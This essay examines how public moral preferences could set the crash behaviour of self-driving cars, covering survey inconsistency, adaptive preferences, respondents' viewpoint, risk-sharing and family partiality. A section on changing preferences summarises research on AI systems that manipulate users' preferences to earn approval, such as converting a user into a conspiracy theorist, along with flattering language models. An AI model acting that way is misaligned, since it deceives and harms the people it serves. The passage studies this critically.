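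Group totals can also hide instability. In a second set of experiments, the researchers could compare each person's choices with their own valuations. The group totals again rarely ruled out stable preferences, but the researchers rejected stability in about 80% of the groups they analysed when they used the individual data and some further assumptions about noise. A survey that asks each person each question once can't show whether preferences are stable.

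In the Moral Machine, inconsistent answers are more likely to misrepresent a small majority than a large one. Respondents spared pedestrians over passengers by 0.10, or about 55% to 45%. If people who favour passengers give the opposite answer 20% of the time and people who favour pedestrians do so 6% of the time, only about 47% actually favour pedestrians. The same correction leaves the preference for saving more lives at about 75%. Nobody has measured whether these rates differ between the two sides of a crash dilemma, so we can't tell whether the majority for pedestrians is real. The majority for saving more lives holds unless people are far less consistent about crash dilemmas than about kidney allocation.

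Researchers could reduce the problem by asking each question several times and using each person's most common answer. In the example above, asking three times still gives B a tiny majority, but asking five times gives A about 52%. This works if the errors are independent, but not if people misread the question in the same way every time or if their answers depend on the kind of task. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found that people can judge one act more moral than another in one task, then reverse that judgment in a different task that ought to give the same result. If people have really changed their minds, the most common answer may be one they no longer accept.

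### Which answer should count?

Parfit imagines a young Russian who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. When he is middle-aged and asks her to let him revoke it, she has to decide whether she owes her loyalty to him as he is now or to the young man she made the promise to.

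A manufacturer that keeps using a ten-year-old survey is in a similar position, but has less reason to keep the original answer. The young Russian foresaw that he would change his mind and asked his wife to ignore the change, but survey respondents made no such request. Without one, it seems right to use the public's current views, because the people who now live with the cars have at least as much claim to be consulted as their younger selves.

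In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should combine the utilities of their past, present and future selves in a weighted average. This treats one life much like a group of voters, so the person must decide how much weight each self gets. They must also estimate what their future selves will want, which may depend on the decision.

That last difficulty is the subject of Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe a person's state of mind at time $t$ as $\theta_t$ and the value that this state assigns to the AI's action $a_t$ as $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, so it matters which state of mind does the evaluating. (Their full model also includes the state of the world.) Two simple goals for the AI are to maximise

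$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t) \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

The first sum uses the person's original preferences to evaluate everything, while the second uses the preferences the person has at the time of each action.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one +100. By the second sum, the total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so the system should convert him. By the first sum, the system should not convert him if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the theories, it should keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them.

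Carroll and colleagues compare eight such goals and find problems with all of them. Judging the system by people's final preferences gives it even more incentive to manipulate them, since their earlier objections no longer count. Judging it by the preferences people would have had without it rules out some manipulation, but also gives it no credit for helping them think better than they would have alone. A stricter goal allows only actions that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, but often the only option that meets this standard is to do nothing.

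### When the technology changes what people accept

The same questions arise when a product changes the views of a whole society. Suppose 60% of people today say a car should give passengers and pedestrians equal protection, but manufacturers sell only cars that put passengers first. Ten years later, 60% of people approve of those cars. A rule of following current preferences would then justify programming cars this way, partly because manufacturers ignored the public's preferences at the start.

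Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gave philosophers their standard account of adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person deciding that they should. In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. People who approve of passenger-first cars because no other kind is on sale are in much the same position as the fox.

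But not every preference that adjusts to circumstances is suspect. People might come to accept the cars because they have seen them prevent many deaths, which is learning from experience. Donald Bruckner (2009) defends adaptive preferences that the person endorses on reflection. On this approach, researchers could tell people how the lack of alternatives may have affected their views and ask whether they still approve. This would identify some suspect preferences, though someone who has spent ten years getting used to a rule may also have got used to the reasons people give for it.

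Much depends on whether anyone gains from changing people's minds. A fixed program for handling crashes cannot plan to make itself popular, so any effect it has on public opinion is a side effect. A manufacturer whose cars must follow the latest survey has a motive to influence the survey, for example by advertising how well its cars protect children in the back seat. An AI system trained to win approval may also learn to influence opinion, without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues point to language models that flatter their users and recommendation systems that promote clickbait.

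Making such a system consider only the near future can remove its incentive to persuade people slowly, because the reward would come too late to count. But it can also give the system more reason to use clickbait, which brings an immediate reward, because the system ignores the later loss of users' trust.

Asking whether people prefer self-driving cars to a world without them doesn't settle which crash program to use either. If the cars greatly reduce road deaths, people might prefer them to human drivers both before and after their introduction, whichever program they run. Comparing similar cities where cars with different programs are on sale would be more useful. If approval of putting passengers first rises only where cars that do so are common, the cars have probably affected people's views. Researchers would still have to ask people why they approve, since approval could rise because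 people learn that the cars are safe or because they forget that the cars could be programmed differently.

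## Can moral preferences be measured out of context?

Even someone whose moral preferences never change could give survey answers they wouldn't stand by in a real crash, or as a rule for every car on the road. Moral Machine visitors look at the crash from above, as uninvolved observers. They know who will die but almost nothing about what led to the crash, and they judge one accident at a time. Researchers have changed some of these conditions to see whether people's answers change.

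### Who the respondent imagines being

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an onlooker. In the first of their seven studies, a self-driving car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian, and participants chose the outcome they thought was correct for the car's program. The researchers analysed answers from 609 US residents. Of those who imagined being the passenger, 32% chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 23% of those who imagined being the pedestrian and 31% of the onlookers.

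People favoured the position they imagined being in, but about two thirds of those who imagined being passengers still chose their own death. A bias of this size could reverse the Moral Machine's narrow majority for sparing pedestrians over passengers, but not its large majority for saving more lives.

Frank and colleagues also gave some participants five seconds to answer and others 30. In two later studies, the car is heading for a barrier and can save whoever is inside only by swerving into a pedestrian. These percentages of participants chose to kill the pedestrian:

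| Imagined position | One passenger, 5 seconds | One passenger, 30 seconds | Two passengers, 5 seconds | Two passengers, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian** | 17% | 24% | 4% | 60% |
| **Passenger** | 22% | 41% | 29% | 50% |
| **Onlooker** | 22% | 29% | 26% | 42% |

When there were two passengers and only five seconds to decide, hardly any participants who imagined being the pedestrian chose to die. With 30 seconds, 60% did, ten points more than the share of imagined passengers who chose the pedestrian's death. Each group had only about 50 people, so the difference could be chance, but the imagined pedestrians showed no sign of protecting themselves when they had 30 seconds. A further study, in which one of the two passengers was a child, had a similar result. The imagined passengers were more willing than the imagined pedestrians to kill the pedestrian, but only under time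 pressure.

The comparison between fast and slow answers isn't entirely fair, because the researchers excluded anyone in the 30-second groups who answered within seven seconds, and these may have been the people who found the choice easy. Still, an engineer has months to write a program, so the slower answers are a better guide to what people think the program should do.

*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four similar experiments in Germany with 1,390 participants in total. Each person imagined being in one position and judged 16 crashes. In two of the experiments, the car had one passenger and one, two, five or ten pedestrians in its path. In the other two, it had one pedestrian in its path and the number of passengers varied in the same way.

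People who imagined themselves as pedestrians were always the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people who imagined themselves as passengers were always the least willing. The overall difference between them had an effect size (Cohen's *w*) of between 0.22 and 0.26, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 is medium. But people in every position became more willing to save the larger group as it grew. Even among those who imagined themselves as passengers, most wanted the car to kill them if that would save several pedestrians.

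The bias faded more in some experiments than in others. In the two that recruited mainly on a university campus, with participants aged about 25 on average, the difference between imagined pedestrians and passengers more than halved as the larger group went from one person to ten. In the two that used an online panel, with an average age of nearly 50, it barely shrank. So it would be risky to conclude from student samples that self-interest disappears once enough lives are at stake.

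People might also have exaggerated their willingness to die in order to look good. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment with a method that hides individual answers. Participants consider two statements together, one about the sensitive matter and one whose frequency is known, such as having a birthday in November or December, and report only whether exactly one is true of them. Researchers can then estimate how common the sensitive answer is without knowing who gave it. Participants seemed just as willing to sacrifice themselves under this method, so they probably meant what they said, though imagining one's death on a screen is still very different from facing it.

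Participants in both sets of experiments answered a question about moral preferences, namely what the car should do, but their answers partly reflected what would be good for them. Asking only onlookers doesn't guarantee neutrality. In one of the panel experiments, onlookers answered almost exactly like passengers whenever the car had two or more people in it, perhaps because both groups wanted to save more lives. Other researchers have put respondents' relatives in the car, or shown people every position at once.

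### What a bare dilemma leaves out

Small details that seem morally irrelevant can change people's answers. In another of Frank and colleagues' studies, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that participants would kill the pedestrian rather than the passenger. Nobody was driving in either version, but participants may have felt that a person in the front seat was in charge.

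Unexpectedly, participants were also slightly less willing to kill a pedestrian jaywalking at a red light than one on a crosswalk. The evidence for this is weak, but the result is very different from the strong preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians in the Moral Machine. One possible reason is that Moral Machine visitors see legal and illegal crossings in the same session, which draws attention to the difference, while Frank and colleagues showed each participant only one version.

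Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, gave people a much fuller description. Their 87 participants, mostly students in the Netherlands, chose between pairs of actions a car could take. For each action, they read about the physical and psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had lived, whether the car broke the law, and the environmental damage. The researchers then fitted a weight to each level of each feature, much as in the voting system built from Moral Machine answers.

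The weights depended on how badly people could be hurt. In crashes that would seriously injure or kill someone, an action's score fell by 1.90 if the victim had no responsibility for the danger rather than full responsibility. In cases with at most a minor injury, it fell by only 0.72. Serious environmental damage lowered the score by 0.60 in the severe crashes but by 1.00 in the mild cases. More consistent answers make all the weights larger, so a difference in consistency can't explain why one weight rose and another fell. A survey about deaths therefore can't supply the weights for a program that mostly handles minor injuries.

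The individual weights are also too unreliable to program into a car. In a serious crash, they imply a penalty of 1.87 for a severe legal violation by the car, but a penalty only about 1.15 larger for a death than for a severe injury. Yet all the participants said that physical harm should always count, and only 13% said the same about legality. Many of the estimates were so closely correlated that Gros and colleagues had to drop or merge some of them. Their simplified models predicted about 64% of the choices between two actions, compared with 50% for guessing.

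Many participants wanted more context than even these descriptions gave, such as the weather or how uncertain the outcome was. Only 19% were sure that the six features covered everything a car should consider.

The way researchers present information can matter as much as what they include. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, tested this with 457 professional ethicists and two stories about ordinary human drivers. In one, a mother taking her child to school comes to a yellow light. She is either caring or abusive, she either stops or speeds up, and the trip ends either safely or in a minor collision. About half the ethicists read the stories and the others watched animated videos. All rated the driver's behaviour from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

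| Change in the story | Effect on the rating, text | Effect on the rating, video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Readers rated drivers more highly for breaking the rule, while viewers rated them more highly for obeying it. Cecchini and colleagues are not sure why, though readers may have seen the violations as trivial. In a second study, 146 students watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect, about three points, while obeying the rule and avoiding a collision each added less than one.

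The importance of character is probably exaggerated, because the bad drivers included an abusive parent and a man who was violent to a stray dog, details viewers could hardly ignore. It is also unclear what character would mean for a self-driving car, though people might see a car that brakes late and cuts in as aggressive. More encouragingly, the ethicists' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to their ratings, so people who disagree about trolley problems may still agree about much of ordinary driving.

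The evidence on whether presentation affects people's answers to crash dilemmas is mixed. People gave similar answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas in words and in pictures, and Cecchini and colleagues cite a study that found no difference between text, video and virtual reality. But Gros and colleagues report that more immersive presentations often make people more utilitarian. Anyone who pools survey answers has to choose a format, and that choice may affect the result.

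### One accident or a rule for every car

Asking people about a particular crash may be the wrong approach, even if the crash is described perfectly. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques argues that an algorithm is a policy, not a person, so we should ask what kind of world we would create if every car followed it.

Jaques asks us to picture a supermarket car park where cars always hit an old person rather than a child, a rule that may seem right in a single crash. Children could run around without fear while cars swerved towards the elderly, who would effectively lose access to a public place. If cars instead swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the street, everybody would have a reason to walk in the street, because it would be safer. A rule that spared only law-abiding pedestrians would in effect punish jaywalking with death.

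The car park example is exaggerated, because the rule would apply only when a car couldn't stop. A city might have 200,000 old people and ten crashes a year in which a car must kill either an old person or a child. If cars always killed the old person instead of choosing at random, each old person's yearly risk of death would rise by 1 in 40,000. Few people would stop going shopping because of that. But old people would still have a serious complaint that all ten deaths fall on them, and someone who judges crashes one at a time never has to consider that complaint.

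Jaques also blames the bare scenarios for the preference for people of higher status. Respondents who have to choose between a businessman and a homeless person, knowing nothing else about them, are likely to rely on prejudice. A car couldn't reliably recognise such people anyway.

These are objections to the survey's questions more than to pooling preferences. Researchers could ask people about rules, and tell them how many deaths each rule would cause in each group over a year. Jaques would still want to protect minorities from majority preferences, and points out that thinking about policy raises options that a forced choice leaves out. A city can install guardrails, move crossings and clear sightlines so that such choices arise less often. In the cases that remain, Jaques suggests, the fairest rule may involve chance.

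LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using people's survey answers as a benchmark for machines. A benchmark is a set of data and a way of scoring performance on it, such as the percentage of photographs that a program labels correctly. If the data are survey answers, a high score shows only that the program agrees with the average respondent. This criticism applies to researchers who score language models by their distance from the Moral Machine averages.

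Philosophers vary moral dilemmas to find out why people react differently to similar cases. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 paper about abortion. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push someone onto the track to stop it, although both actions would kill one person and save five. LaCroix concludes that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design, so it makes no sense to test a machine on them.

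That goes too far, because some Moral Machine cases are easy. It would be wrong for a program to kill a child to save a cat. But we know this without polling anyone, which supports LaCroix's main point that agreeing with the public is different from being right. LaCroix accepts that someone who denies there are moral facts could reasonably settle for measuring social acceptance, but objects that researchers often present such measurements as something more.

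Mayer and colleagues agree that trolley-style scenarios can't serve as a blueprint for programming cars, but defend the scenarios as a way to identify which features of a crash people find morally relevant. Physicists similarly remove the air from a chamber to study gravity. But physicists also know how to combine gravity with air resistance, and nobody has a comparable rule for combining moral features. The weights in Gros and colleagues' study changed with the severity of the crash. Simplified cases are therefore good evidence that people care about the number of deaths, but much weaker evidence about how a car should balance that number against age, law and responsibility.

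### Do real cars face crash dilemmas?

Some people in the industry think the debate is unnecessary. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem for cars a myth. On this view, a self-driving car should in theory never get into a situation where it can't prevent an accident. Cyngn, a self-driving vehicle company, similarly suggests on its blog that better driving beforehand would prevent even the few crashes that aren't due to human error.

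A car that slows down beside parked vans has more time to stop if a child runs out, but even careful driving doesn't prevent every collision. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* discusses a case in which a child ran into the road and a self-driving car braked before impact. It also reports that US regulators were investigating Waymo in 2026 because its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses. Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) notes that Waymo has said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. The company wouldn't need such a plan if it expected its cars to avoid every fatal accident.

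But an unavoidable collision is a crash dilemma only if the car has a second option that would harm someone else, and the car must also recognise what both options involve. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) reports that cars can have trouble telling people from shop mannequins, delivery robots and pictures in advertisements. LaCroix recalls the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. The software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, so no rule about age or social status could have helped.

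Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* points out that even a car that detects its surroundings well has to act on many overlapping probabilities rather than choose between two certain outcomes. Crashes that force such a choice are therefore probably very rare, but that doesn't mean they will never happen. A company could support the claim that they never happen by publishing how often its cars had only harmful options and which ones they took.

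Another industry argument is that discussing trolley problems does harm. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warns that it could delay cars that are safer than human drivers. That delay would do serious harm if the cars are safer, but Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't yet know whether they are.

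Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says nearly the opposite of Twohig. *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as writing, "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems." For example, a car may have to decide whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Tesla trains a single neural network on human driving, and Elluswamy thinks this teaches the cars human values. The trolley problem came up again in his February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*.

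Learning from real driving would avoid many of the problems with surveys, because drivers make these choices in context. But their behaviour doesn't show what they think is right, because they also have reasons to protect themselves and save time. Training on many people's driving is still a form of aggregation, but it includes only drivers and leaves out the views of the cyclists they overtake.

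### Spreading risk in ordinary driving

A car affects who is in danger even when nobody gets hurt. Suppose it is overtaking a cyclist while a truck approaches in the other lane. It can pass close to the cyclist, or leave more room and move nearer to the truck. We can measure each person's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by how badly it would hurt them. The figures here are invented:

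| | Car's passenger | Cyclist | Truck driver | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass close to the cyclist** | 100 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,100 |
| **Leave more room** | 620 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,670 |

A car programmed to minimise its own passenger's risk will pass close to a cyclist, while one programmed to minimise total risk will leave more room. Both will get past without touching anyone on almost every trip, but over millions of trips, the first program will injure many more cyclists.

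The driving software from the Technical University of Munich, which Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues published in 2023, takes this approach. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier planner of this kind that follows four ethical principles, and mention critics who think some of them can conflict. Tolksdorf and colleagues themselves object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's side. The two parties to a collision may suffer very different injuries, and one may be better able to predict what the other will do. For instance, a driver with a car in their blind spot doesn't know that it is about to cut in.

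Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three programs in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. One minimised the risk to the self-driving car, $J_{\text{own}}$, and another the risk to everyone else, $J_{\text{others}}$. The third minimised the average of the two:

$$J_{\text{collective}} = \frac{J_{\text{own}} + J_{\text{others}}}{2}$$

Compared with the self-protective program, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22%, depending on how well they could predict what the car would do. It raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9%. The program that counted only the risk to other people did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger.

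The programs also drove differently. In one left turn, the self-protective car went first, while the other two stopped to let another vehicle pass. When merging, the collective car took a narrow gap if other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger one. In these simulations, the other vehicles never reacted to the car, and the researchers chose the levels of uncertainty by hand, so the exact percentages may not hold on real roads. But the results show that a car can make other people safer without putting its passengers in much more danger.

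Other engineers have trained the driving system itself to reduce such risks. *Learning to Drive Ethically* describes a system that receives a penalty based on the probability and severity of a collision and trains more often on rare, dangerous events. In tests on recorded traffic, it reduced this risk more than the systems it was compared with and still drove well.

 The training data for *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) included pedestrians and cyclists, whom the system aims to protect in particular.

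Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a Stanford researcher's proposal to rely on the duties drivers already have to each other. This would settle some cases, but existing rules leave drivers a lot of freedom. For example, a car can often give a cyclist more space than the legal minimum.

Engineers still have to decide how much weight to give each person's risk. Adding up everyone's risk, as the collective program does, can put one cyclist in greater danger to make many bus passengers slightly safer, and someone who gives priority to the worst off would object. Researchers could ask the public about this tradeoff, and about how long passengers should wait behind a cyclist for a safer chance to overtake. Most respondents have both cycled on a road and waited behind a cyclist, but hardly any have had to choose who dies in a crash.

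## May a car act on its passengers' family ties?

Most of the surveys described so far asked about cars carrying strangers. But if a parent buys a car for the school run, its program may one day determine whether their own child or somebody else's survives. Surveys can show whether people think the car should favour the parent's child, but that doesn't settle whether the car may do so.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

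The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, for which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed 1,928 US residents online in 2015. Their six surveys were mostly about a car that can save pedestrians only by killing its passengers.

| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
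| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger? | 23% approved if this saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if it might carry you and a family member? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises casualties, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 267 | How many points out of 100 do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for how moral it is, 50 as a car for other people, 33 as a car to buy |
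| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car? | Median of 21 out of 100 if the government makes it minimise casualties, 59 if not |

Respondents were happy for other people to own cars that sacrifice a passenger to save many pedestrians, but they didn't want the government to require such cars. Even when they imagined riding alone and dying to save ten pedestrians, their average support for regulation was below the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval: 36 to 48).

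Having a relative aboard affected both the moral judgments and the purchases. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts the family scenario to test language models. You and a family member are driving across a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can either run them over or swerve into the river, killing you both. In the original survey, people thought the sacrifice was less moral when they imagined a relative aboard than when they imagined being alone. On average they still approved of it, with a confidence interval of 54 to 66.

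In *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), respondents were especially unwilling to buy a car that minimises casualties when they imagined a relative riding with them. Those who imagined riding alone slightly preferred that car to one that protects its passengers.

All this is weak evidence about what people would buy. Nobody could buy such a car in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions at the start of a public debate may not last. A commentary on *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* also objects that the questions don't fully capture people's willingness to buy. It proposes asking people separately how willing they would be for others to buy each kind of car, though the fourth survey had already come close to this.

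Later studies only partly confirm the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that Joo and Kim (2023) found people rated casualty-minimising algorithms as more ethical and better for society than passenger-protecting ones. In a survey of 580 people in China, respondents showed no clear moral preference between the two but were willing to pay more for the passenger-protecting car.

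Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Respondents chose between cars that always save the greater number, the occupants or pedestrians, and cars that choose at random. In the UK, saving the greater number was the most popular program both as a rule for all cars (55%) and as a car to buy (46%). In Japan, saving pedestrians was the most popular on both questions (55% and 57%). When cars with different programs also had different prices, the average UK respondent needed a discount of about £3,170 to accept a car that saves its occupants instead of the greater number. So when family was not mentioned, these respondents mostly wanted to buy the kind of car they approved of.

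Their choices changed a great deal when the researchers asked them to imagine a young family member who would often be in the car, or who would often be a pedestrian:

| | UK, no relative mentioned | UK, relative imagined | Japan, no relative mentioned | Japan, relative imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Would buy a car that saves occupants (relative often a passenger)** | 23% | 57% | 16% | 40% |
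| **Would buy a car that saves pedestrians (relative often a pedestrian)** | 23% | 50% | 57% | 74% |

Someone who buys a car that saves pedestrians gives up some of their own protection, so selfishness can't explain the second row. Buying such a car also does little to protect the buyer's own child on the walk to school, because nearly all the cars that endanger the child belong to other people. Respondents may have been choosing the car they would like everyone to drive, or following their sympathies. Takaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have prompted people to change their answers.

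### How people judge those who favour relatives

Trolley experiments can separate concern for relatives from concern for oneself, because the person deciding is in no danger. Hao, Liu and Li (2015), in *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, asked 65 Chinese students about a heavy ball rolling towards five strangers. The students could divert it by pulling a string, but it would then badly hurt one other person. Asked what they *should* do, 27 said they should divert the ball towards a stranger but not a relative, and only one said the reverse. When the only way to stop the ball was to push someone in front of it, 18 would push a stranger but not a relative, and nobody would do the reverse.

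The students treated a best friend almost exactly like a relative. In a later experiment with 628 participants, each person considered only one kind of victim, and the results were generally the same. So the difference doesn't depend on asking people to compare their mother with a stranger.

A willingness to protect relatives doesn't always come from a moral judgment, though. In *Hamilton vs. Kant* (2012), Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein found that people were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* (Navarick and Moreno, 2022) points out that the same people rated the two acts as equally wrong. Love for the five brothers seems to have affected what people thought they would do without changing what they thought was right.

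People's judgments of others are better evidence of a recognised duty, because the person judging has no relative to protect. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, told participants about John, who has two new neighbours moving in, a stranger and a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In stories like this one, participants gave an average moral rating of 5.35 out of 7 to someone who helped the relative instead of the stranger, and 4.91 to someone who did the opposite. When only one person needed help, they rated someone who helped a stranger slightly higher than someone who helped a relative (6.27 compared with 6.07). People admire kindness to strangers, but less so when it leaves a relative without help.

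In that research, participants learned what someone did before judging whether the person had met an obligation, so their opinion of the person could have affected their answer. McManus, Mason and Young (2021), in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*, therefore asked about obligations before revealing what happened. Across two experiments with 1,310 participants, people thought siblings had the strongest obligation to help each other, followed by cousins and then strangers. Participants' assumptions about how close two people were and how often they had helped each other tracked these judgments better than genetic relatedness did. This fits Scheffler's view that obligations come from valuable relationships, and it may explain why the Chinese students put friends on a par with family. The 2021 paper also cites earlier studies in which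 people thought less of someone who helped several strangers instead of one family member.

But helping with furniture is very different from a crash, and a role can change what people expect. In the last of the 2020 studies, with 388 participants, a professor has time to meet only one of two students, one of whom is her cousin's daughter. This time, participants thought better of her if she helped the stranger. McManus and colleagues conclude that people value partiality in private life but not in roles that call for fairness.

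Navarick and Moreno suspected that this might not hold when somebody could die. They asked 431 students to imagine deciding which of two shooting victims a hospital would treat first. The students rated their cousin or daughter as more morally deserving of immediate care than a stranger, and said they would be more likely to choose her. When the only danger was a moderate risk of injury from a fall, they no longer rated a cousin as more deserving. But these students were thinking about their own relatives, whereas the people judging the professor had no stake. If a nurse saved her own cousin first, the families of other patients might judge her very differently.

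### Selfishness, weakness of will or duty?

People who approve of one car and buy another may simply be selfish. They may be weak-willed, which means that they act against their own judgment of what they should do. Or they may think that they have a duty to protect their family, even though more people would survive if everyone's car minimised casualties. Three questions would help to tell these explanations apart:

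| | Selfishness | Weakness of will | Family duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would you want the protective car if your child rode in it without you?** | Less than for yourself | Yes, though you think you shouldn't | Yes, and you think you should |
| **Is it wrong for another parent to buy one?** | Probably yes | Yes | No |
| **Would you welcome a law that took away your own choice?** | No | Yes | No |

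Selfishness can't be the whole explanation, because involving a relative made a large difference to what people in the UK and Japan would buy, including when they imagined the relative outside the car.

Weakness of will is the least convincing explanation. A smoker who wants to quit may welcome a ban on smoking at work, and a weak-willed car buyer should likewise welcome a law that makes every car minimise casualties. Most respondents in 2015 didn't welcome such a law, but they may have distrusted the government or disliked any law that could get them killed, so this evidence isn't decisive.

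The kin experiments suggest that people recognise a duty to their family. But the average respondent in 2015 thought it more moral to sacrifice a relative than to kill 10 or 20 pedestrians, so the duty probably has limited weight. The question may also have missed some support for the duty, because someone could think that saving 20 strangers is the morally better outcome and still think that a mother does nothing wrong by protecting her son. None of these studies asked whether it would be wrong for a parent to buy the protective car, or included a case in which the child rides without the parent. An ordinary survey could add both at little expense.

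### Whom does the car act for?

Even if parents have such a duty, it doesn't follow that a car may act on it. A self-driving car can't be morally responsible for anything, so it makes decisions on behalf of people who can be. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) calls the question of whom the car represents the "moral proxy problem". The car might represent its user, who would otherwise be driving, or those who control many cars at once, such as the manufacturer or a regulator acting for the public.

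Thoma shows that the answer can matter even when no family is involved. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths (0.002 instead of 0.003), but a driver might reasonably stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. A manufacturer whose cars will face this choice 100,000 times can expect 300 deaths if they all stay in lane and 200 if they all change, with less than a 1% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250. A policy of always staying in lane is therefore very hard to defend, even though the same caution seems reasonable in one driver. Thoma adds in a shorter article that hardly anyone had to make one decision for so many cases before self-driving cars, because laws could only loosely control what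 drivers did in an emergency.

The two perspectives differ even more when family ties are involved. Suppose the brakes fail in 100 cars, each with one child inside and two children on the crossing ahead. Each car's owner is the parent of the child inside and has a special reason to save that child. The manufacturer isn't related to any of the 300 children. A program that protects passengers will kill 200 children, and one that minimises casualties will kill 100. If the manufacturer decides on its own behalf, it has no reason to choose the first program. If it decides on behalf of each owner, it may have 100 reasons to choose it, though the parents of the other 200 children have the same kind of reason to save theirs.

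One reason to treat the car as the user's proxy is that we may want to hold the user responsible for what it does. It seems unfair to blame Ella for a death caused by a program she had no say in and couldn't justify from her own position. She may also have to live with the memory of the crash. Another reason is that governments should avoid imposing one moral view where reasonable people disagree, and can often do this by letting individuals decide.

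But these reasons apply only if the decision is the user's to make. Thoma notes that overriding someone's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. Parents' choices about their children's schools and bedtimes mostly affect their own family, but a crash program also determines what happens to people who never agreed to ride in the car and can't know how its owner has set it.

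Luck also matters. Two parents may buy the same car and choose the same program, but only one may have the brakes fail with a child on the road. Thoma cites Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who conclude that users should share responsibility as a group. Shared responsibility makes it more natural to choose the program with all of its effects in mind.

### Can a parent delegate a duty to a machine?

A defender of family ties can argue that the car acts for the parent in the same way as a babysitter:

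1. Parents have a duty to protect their children that strangers don't share.
2. Parents can carry out this duty through other people and through things they buy, such as babysitters and child seats.
3. A self-driving car does what the parent would otherwise do behind the wheel.
4. So the car may protect the child as the parent would.

The second premise is plausible. If two children fall into a pond, a babysitter is allowed to pull out the one in her care first, even though she has no family tie to either. People already buy large, heavy cars to protect their families, although these cars are more dangerous to everyone else. If that is acceptable, a program that gives the passengers some priority may seem acceptable too.

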